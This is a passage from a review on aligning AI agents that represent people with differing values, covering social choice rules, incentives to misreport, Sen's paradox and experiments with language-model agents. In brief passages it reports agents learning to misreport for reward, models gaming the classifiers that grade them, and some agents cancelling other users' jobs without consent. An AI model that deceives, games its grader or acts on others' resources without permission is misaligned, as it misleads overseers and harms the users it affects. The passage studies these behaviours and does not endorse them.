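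Similar agents are not always a sign of abuse. A thousand residents with the same values may well choose the same model with the same settings, which would make their agents identical. They should still count a thousand times, because a thousand people feel the cold. Counting distinct policies instead of people would treat them as one person because they agree. This would be the same mistake as merging a minority into a larger group because their weights are close, except that it would hurt majorities.

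### Whether agents gain by misreporting

Under the sum rule, the second person can change the outcome from A, worth 1 to them, to C, worth 4, by multiplying all their reported utilities by ten. Under the product rule, this has no effect on which option wins, but the same person can still get C by understating the value of B, the compromise. If they report 1 for B instead of 3, the product for B falls from 90 to 30, and C wins with 64. Under the worst-off rule, people can gain by claiming to be worse off than they are. The first person would get C, worth 4 to them, if they reported truthfully, but by claiming that C is worth only 2 they can get B, worth 6.

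A theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that this problem is not limited to these three rules. If at least three options can win and people may have any preferences, every deterministic rule either makes one person a dictator or sometimes lets someone get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences.

An agent can learn to lie without being programmed to. If its reports are among its actions and its reward is its owner's result, trial and error will lead it to the reports that increase that reward. This can be damaging, as cooperation among the COOPER agents dropped once they could manipulate the reputation scores they passed on. *MPAC* lists incentives to misreport among the ways in which agents with different owners differ from a team with one owner. Its answer is partly a record that lets each owner check afterwards who decided what and on what information. Such a record can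 expose a false claim about a battery's charge, but it can't show that someone exaggerated how much they dislike a cold bedroom.

Payments can remove the incentive to misreport in some cases. Under one well-known scheme, the group chooses the option with the highest reported sum, and each person pays for the loss that their report causes the others. If the second person exaggerates tenfold, the group chooses C instead of A, and the others get a total of 8 instead of 15. The second person gains 3 from the lie but must pay 7, and would pay nothing for telling the truth. The scheme works only if utilities can be measured in money, and then a poor household's cold evening may count for less than a rich household's warm swimming pool. It also works only if the group maximises total utility, a rule many people would reject as unfair. Designers may have to accept some dishonesty in exchange for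 a fairer rule, or rely on observed behaviour, which is harder to fake than a reported number.

### Whether one system can be fair to everyone

One argument for giving each person an agent is that no single system can be fairly aligned with many stakeholders, as Henselmans, Libert and colleagues (2026) argue in a manuscript, *Unified AI Alignment Is Impossible*. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) places this result among impossibility theorems such as Arrow's and describes an exception. If all the stakeholders prefer the same option and every relevant authority permits it, no paradox like those of the economist Amartya Sen can arise.

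Sen's 1970 theorem concerns who has the authority to decide as well as what people prefer. His example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the second read it. The second would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread.

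1. Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is the prude's own business, so nobody should read it rather than the prude.
2. Whether the other man reads it or nobody does is his own business, so he should read it rather than nobody.
3. Both would rather the prude read it than the other man, so the prude should.

Each option loses to another, so none can be chosen. A system that respects every unanimous preference must therefore sometimes overrule a person about their own affairs. The three welfare functions avoid Arrow's theorem by comparing the sizes of people's utilities, but Sen's result still applies to them because they all respect unanimity.

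Separate agents don't remove the conflict either. If each man has an agent that controls only his own reading, the prude's agent leaves the book alone and the other man's agent picks it up, though both men would prefer that the prude read it instead. Each man keeps authority over his own reading, but the outcome violates unanimity. The agents might agree that the prude will read the book if the other man gives it up, but once he has given it up, the prude would rather leave it closed, so they would need some way to enforce the deal. Using several agents offers a different choice of which condition to give up, and room to bargain about it.

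Habib and colleagues argue in *Mission Impossible* that no single non-degenerate policy can satisfy groups that make consistent but opposite moral judgments about the same action in the same context. This is nearly true by definition, since no policy can both take an action and refrain from it. Their more interesting claim is that combining the judgments can produce a policy that is misaligned with every group. Similarly, a driver who averages advice to pass a tree on the left with advice to pass it on the right may hit the tree.

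How much these results should worry a designer depends on how often such conflicts occur. Sen's paradox arises only when people care strongly about what others do in private, and it would vanish if the prude were indifferent to the other man's reading. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that where an AI system has little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own system, and parties that disagree lose only the gains from cooperation. Disagreement becomes dangerous when the effects on others are large. This argument therefore applies better to appointment assistants than to a shared power grid, where keeping one home comfortable can leave another short of power.

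People who disagree about the best outcome may still agree about bad ones. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that nearly everyone would rank many outcomes below the status quo, so misalignment may be easier to agree on than alignment. A group could unanimously rule those outcomes out. This would protect people from catastrophe, but the group would still have to choose among the remaining outcomes. For that choice, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recommends choosing the rule for combining preferences deliberately, and warns that improvised rules may marginalise groups and create conflict between people, or between the AI systems that represent them. An impossibility theorem is useful here because the designer has to say which of its conditions the system will break. The Aithos Foundation,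 which published some of this research, also holds that a single value system would be "undesirable" as well as impossible. The theorem doesn't support that further claim, which needs a moral argument.

An agent may fail to choose the best option even when all stakeholders agree on it. Libert and colleagues tested nine leading language models on versions of three dilemmas in which added information made one option better for every stakeholder and permitted by every authority. Each model faced 1,000 of these trials per dilemma. In one dilemma, an agent for a financial service could either tell a customer about its data policy or send a link. GPT-5.4 chose the unanimously preferred option every time. Claude Sonnet kept disclosing the details even after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

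## Language-model agents trained or instructed to hold different values

Most of the agents described so far started with random behaviour, so researchers could trace what they did later to their rewards and learning parameters. A language model already has tendencies before anyone gives it a moral reward, because it has learned from human text and its developer has usually trained it further to be helpful and harmless. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o play a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first, and changing the payoffs made little difference. Human participants facing the same payoffs had cooperated 30% of the time. Two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost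 never cooperated. Researchers therefore have to compare a "moral" language-model agent with the original model before attributing its cooperation to the moral training.

Researchers give these agents different values in three ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to increase the reward it receives for its actions. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the parameters so that the model imitates correct answers prepared in advance, rather than learning from the results of its own actions. Role prompting describes the agent's values in written instructions and leaves the parameters unchanged.

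### Training on moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. The model reads a description of the prisoner's dilemma and answers with one of two permitted moves. Proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that keeps each update small, then makes well-rewarded answers more likely. They trained separate versions of the model on the game reward, on utilitarian or deontological rewards like those described earlier, and on the game reward combined with the deontological penalty.

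One experiment tested whether moral training can undo selfish training. The model learned from its game reward for 500 episodes and then from a moral reward, and it unlearned its selfish strategy. This is encouraging for designers, who rarely start with an untrained model. But the model had learned the selfish habit recently and in the same game, and habits from its original training may be harder to change.

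The researchers also tried the trained models on four other two-player games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but the utilitarian model cooperated too much. This may be because cooperating always raises the players' total in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model can earn the utilitarian reward there by learning either to raise the total or simply to pick the cooperative move. These lead to different choices only in a game where cooperating lowers the total. In such a game, the utilitarian reward would favor defecting, but a model trained on the prisoner's dilemma might keep cooperating.

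*MoralReason* criticises these transfer tests because the new games resemble the training game, which makes it hard to show that the model has learned a general principle. It also objects that the reward covered only the model's moves, not its reasoning.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how models trained with different objectives play against each other. It used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight training runs per method. In a game called Trust-and-Split, some models learned from the sum of both players' rewards, as a utilitarian agent does, and others learned only from their own. A third group trained with Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how an agent's actions affect its opponent's behaviour. These models cooperated with each other and with the summed-reward models, and they avoided exploitation by the models that learned only from their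 own reward. The utilitarian and kind agents in the small games lacked this selective cooperation, which Advantage Alignment produced without a moral reward.

### Fine-tuning on worked examples

Lu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to turn GPT-4o into a rational agent and a moral agent. Both maximise

U = (1 − κ) · V + κ · V*

where V is the agent's expected payoff against the partner it expects to meet, and V* is what it would get if the partner followed the agent's own strategy. The rational agent has κ = 0, so only V counts. The moral agent has κ = 0.5. The second term expresses Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way, so it is closer to his ethics than a penalty for one kind of defection.

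Suppose two players each get 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. A rational second player betrays a cooperator, because 90 is more than 81. For the moral agent, V* is 81 if it cooperates when it moves first and returns cooperation when it moves second. If it instead betrays cooperators when it moves second, V* is 62, the average of 34 and 90, because it is equally likely to play either role. With the beliefs about partners that Lu and colleagues used, returning cooperation has a total score of 65.3 and betrayal 56.6, so the moral agent returns cooperation.

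Each agent learned from 400 such games, each with the calculation and the best answer. The table shows how often the agents cooperated afterwards, averaged over six sets of payoffs.

| Player | Moving first | After the other cooperates | After the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| Original GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Rational agent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral agent | 98% | 89% | 6% |

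The two agents now differ sharply in whether they return cooperation. Lu and colleagues had first tried role prompts that described GPT-4o as purely self-interested or as partly Kantian. Both versions cooperated often, and neither responded to the payoffs as its description implied. The prompts contained no formula or decision procedure, so more detailed ones might have worked better.

The rational agent still makes a mistake when it moves first. It always cooperates, even when its own stated beliefs imply that cooperating would earn about 28 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training examples included too many games in which cooperating first was the best move. This shows a limit of imitation, since a model that learned from the payoffs themselves would have had a chance to discover the mistake.

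The differences carried over to a simulated market with two competing firms. When the prompt encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set close to monopoly prices, the rational agent set lower prices, and the moral agent set the lowest. When the prompt encouraged competition, the rational agent priced at the Nash equilibrium and the moral agent priced well below it. Customers would benefit from the moral agent, but the firm it acts for might not want an agent that charges less than competition requires.

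### One trained agent for each value

*Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (Dognin, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that trains a separate language model for each of five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each value, a classifier estimates how likely an answer is to respect it, and a copy of a 12-billion-parameter chat model learns by reinforcement learning with that estimate as the reward. On new questions, the average estimate rose from between 74% and 92%, depending on the value, to between 92% and 99%. The same classifiers provided the training reward and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from the models learning to write answers that score well without respecting the values more.

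A separate model, the combiner, receives the question, the five answers and the user's moral profile, a list of numbers showing how strongly the user holds each value. It then writes one reply. After training on 91,000 examples, its replies shared more wording with the reference answers than the other models' replies did. This is weak evidence of moral agreement, since "you should tell her" and "you should not tell her" share most of their words. The other models had not been trained on this collection of answers, so the comparison also doesn't show that the five agents contributed anything. A Llama model that was simply told to combine the agents' answers scored lowest.

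Later work has developed training and combining separately. *MoralReason* trained the small model Qwen-3-4B on part of a set of 680 dilemmas and kept the rest for testing. The reward depended on both the model's choice and its reasoning under a given ethical theory. On unseen dilemmas, its alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. The score is the theory's share of a total of 1, after a conversion that can exaggerate small differences, so a rise of 0.757 does not mean that the model changed its choice in 75.7% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which action each theory recommends, so Qwen learned Claude's interpretation of the theories.

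*Fair Agents* replaces the trained combiner with voting. In its tourism example, separate agents represent travellers, businesses and third parties such as local residents. Each agent ranks possible recommendations without seeing the others' preferences, and a voting rule merges the rankings. An agent doesn't have to be a language model, since a simple filter could ensure that small hotels get enough exposure. The proposal has no experimental results yet, but a small example shows why it plans to compare several rules:

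| Agent | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers | old town | lake | valley | spa |
| Businesses | old town | lake | spa | valley |
| Residents | lake | valley | spa | old town |

The Borda rule gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. The lake wins with 7 points to the old town's 6. The Copeland rule compares the options in pairs, and the old town wins because two of the three agents prefer it to every alternative. In the framework, designers can also split third parties into several agents. If residents and environmental groups each had an agent with the residents' ranking, the old town would no longer have a majority, so who gets an agent can matter as much as which voting rule is used.

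### When moral demands and payoffs conflict

Lu and colleagues' moral agents learned from a reward that included morality. A deployed model may instead face a moral expectation that conflicts with its payoff. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in this situation without telling them which to pursue.

The models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which players pay into a shared fund that benefits everyone. The researchers presented each game in neutral terms and in three business settings. In the first, two firms choose whether to train their AI products on data that violates users' privacy. If only one does, it wins 75% of the new users. In the second, business partners can misreport earnings they have contracted to share. In the third, competitors can use a cheaper process that harms the environment.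 The opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and in half the conditions a low payoff could end the game early.

Every model cooperated more in the moral settings. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% in the neutral games to 68%. No model behaved morally throughout, and the average in the moral settings ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. All nine models cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game. For most models, cooperation was highest with a business partner under contract and lowest when the issue was privacy, where the victims are outsiders.

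These scores count every defection as immoral, even against an opponent that always defects. An agent that returned cooperation and punished defection would score only about 50%, because half of its opponents never cooperate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56% and matched its opponent's last move 76% of the time, more than any other model, so it may have been reciprocating, a policy many people would defend. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment is more useful as a warning that describing the moral stakes to a model does not determine how it will weigh them against its payoff.

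### How alike the agents turn out to be

Building a society of agents with different values requires agents that behave differently. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports a pilot with 540 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. In groups of four, the agents decided how much to withdraw from a shared stock over eight periods. Each agent then stated how much it would withdraw for every possible average withdrawal by the others.

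Among these agents, 92% of those based on Claude, 100% of those based on Llama and 95% of those based on Nova were the same cooperative type, whose withdrawals depend on what others do. None was a free rider, whereas about 30% of people are in a similar test based on a different game. The agents did respond to incentives. When agents that ran out of reserves were permanently removed, Llama and Nova agents changed their stated plans to taking roughly what they needed to survive, but there were still no free riders.

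Downes and colleagues argue that language models lack diversity because they learn to predict text and have never had anything at stake. The pilot cannot establish this, because the game contained no real dilemma. Every agent received all it asked for, whatever the others took, so there was nothing to free-ride on. The agents also had no assigned personalities or values, and copies of one model with the same instructions would be expected to behave alike. The pilot shows that running many copies does not create diversity by itself, but it did not test whether assigning different personalities or values would. The role prompts of Lu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a short description is enough.

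Agents that are too similar can get less done even when they want the same thing. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between service A, which could complete six jobs, and service B, which could complete two. In one condition, all nine agents based on Claude Haiku chose A in each of 24 trials after reading that A had just completed a job, so they completed six jobs per trial and left B idle. They could not see each other's choices, but if each had randomised, choosing B with a probability of 2/9, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

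### One agent per user or one for everyone

Giving each person an agent is meant to protect their separate interests, but the approach still has little support from research on language models. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews over 200 publications on universal, national, industry and organisational values, and explicitly leaves out the values of individuals.

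*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared how well a group of users was served by a team of agents, one for each user, and by a single coordinator for everyone. It used up to five models and 77 scenarios. The users wanted different things from a shared resource, but the agents had no assigned moral values. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in three of the four settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in these teams could exchange messages.

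| Shared resource | Coordinator (Opus, Sonnet) | One agent per user (Opus, Sonnet) | One agent per user, with a remedy (Opus, Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64, 32 | 30, 12 | better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for a software release | 92, 93 | 81, 78 | 97, 97 |
| Clinic calendar | 84, 74 | 71, 65 | 95, 92 |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

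The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Most of the failures in the group bookings seemed to be timing problems. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view when ordering only 47–67% of the time. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and made the agent read its messages before ordering, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% in reruns without this change.

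More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other did better than those that could, 81% against 70% in matched episodes. The agents without messaging still shared the calendar and patient notes, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

These results are less discouraging than the title suggests for designers who want to give each person an agent, because the remedies kept one agent per user and added a common procedure. For the computing budget, the procedure was an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one once they knew the release manager's order of priority. At the clinic, all the agents received firmer rules for booking urgent patients.

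Each remedy needs somebody with the authority to set priorities, however, and users with conflicting moral values may not accept such an authority. The scoring also favours a coordinator, because in the computing and software settings Paliskara and colleagues measured the total value of completed work, which is a sum rule. A user whose job came last might prefer an agent of their own even if the total were lower. The experiments show that separate agents can waste a great deal through poor coordination, but they do not show whether people would consider the coordinator's choices fair.

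### Consistency before different values

A household's agent can represent its owner's values only if it makes the same decision when the same situation is worded differently. Libert and colleagues argue that this kind of moral competence has to come before any particular moral content. They require an agent to recognise an option that everyone prefers, keep its decisions the same under rewording, shift them in only one direction as the stakes rise, and avoid choosing nearly at random.

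These conditions don't establish which values are right. In the dilemma about a financial service's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed its instruction to withhold them in 85–90% of cases. Both scored about 0.8 out of 1 for competence. An agent may also change its decision for a good reason. When asked whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, Claude Sonnet did so in 96% of trials when the upgrade cost little and in 2% when it cost half the customer's monthly pension.

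Libert and colleagues found that rewording a dilemma changed how often models acted, even when the facts stayed the same. They wrote five versions of each dilemma and ran each version 100 times at every level of stakes. For eight of the nine models, two versions of the same dilemma at the same stakes could differ by more than 50 percentage points in how often the model acted. The largest gap was 99 points. Backmann and colleagues found that rewording changed their morality scores by an average of only 1.8 points, but they tested two models in two conditions and reported an average, while Libert and colleagues looked for the worst case among nine models. Rewording can also have little effect on a model that strongly favors one choice, yet change the decision of a model that is almost evenly split. Both results can therefore be right, and the small average gives little protection to a user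 whose request happens to be worded badly.

Comparing agents' answers with human answers would miss much of this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios. Such a test works poorly when the people an agent might represent disagree, and a match on one wording of a scenario is weak evidence that the model will match on another.

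The nine models had no special moral training, so moral rewards or fine-tuning might make agents more consistent. Repeating the experiments of Tennant and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues with reworded games could test this. Libert and colleagues used only three dilemmas, each with a single decision. They advise against using their scores as a training reward for now. A model could raise its score by holding rigidly to one preference, which would make it more consistent but less able to respond to the person it acts for.
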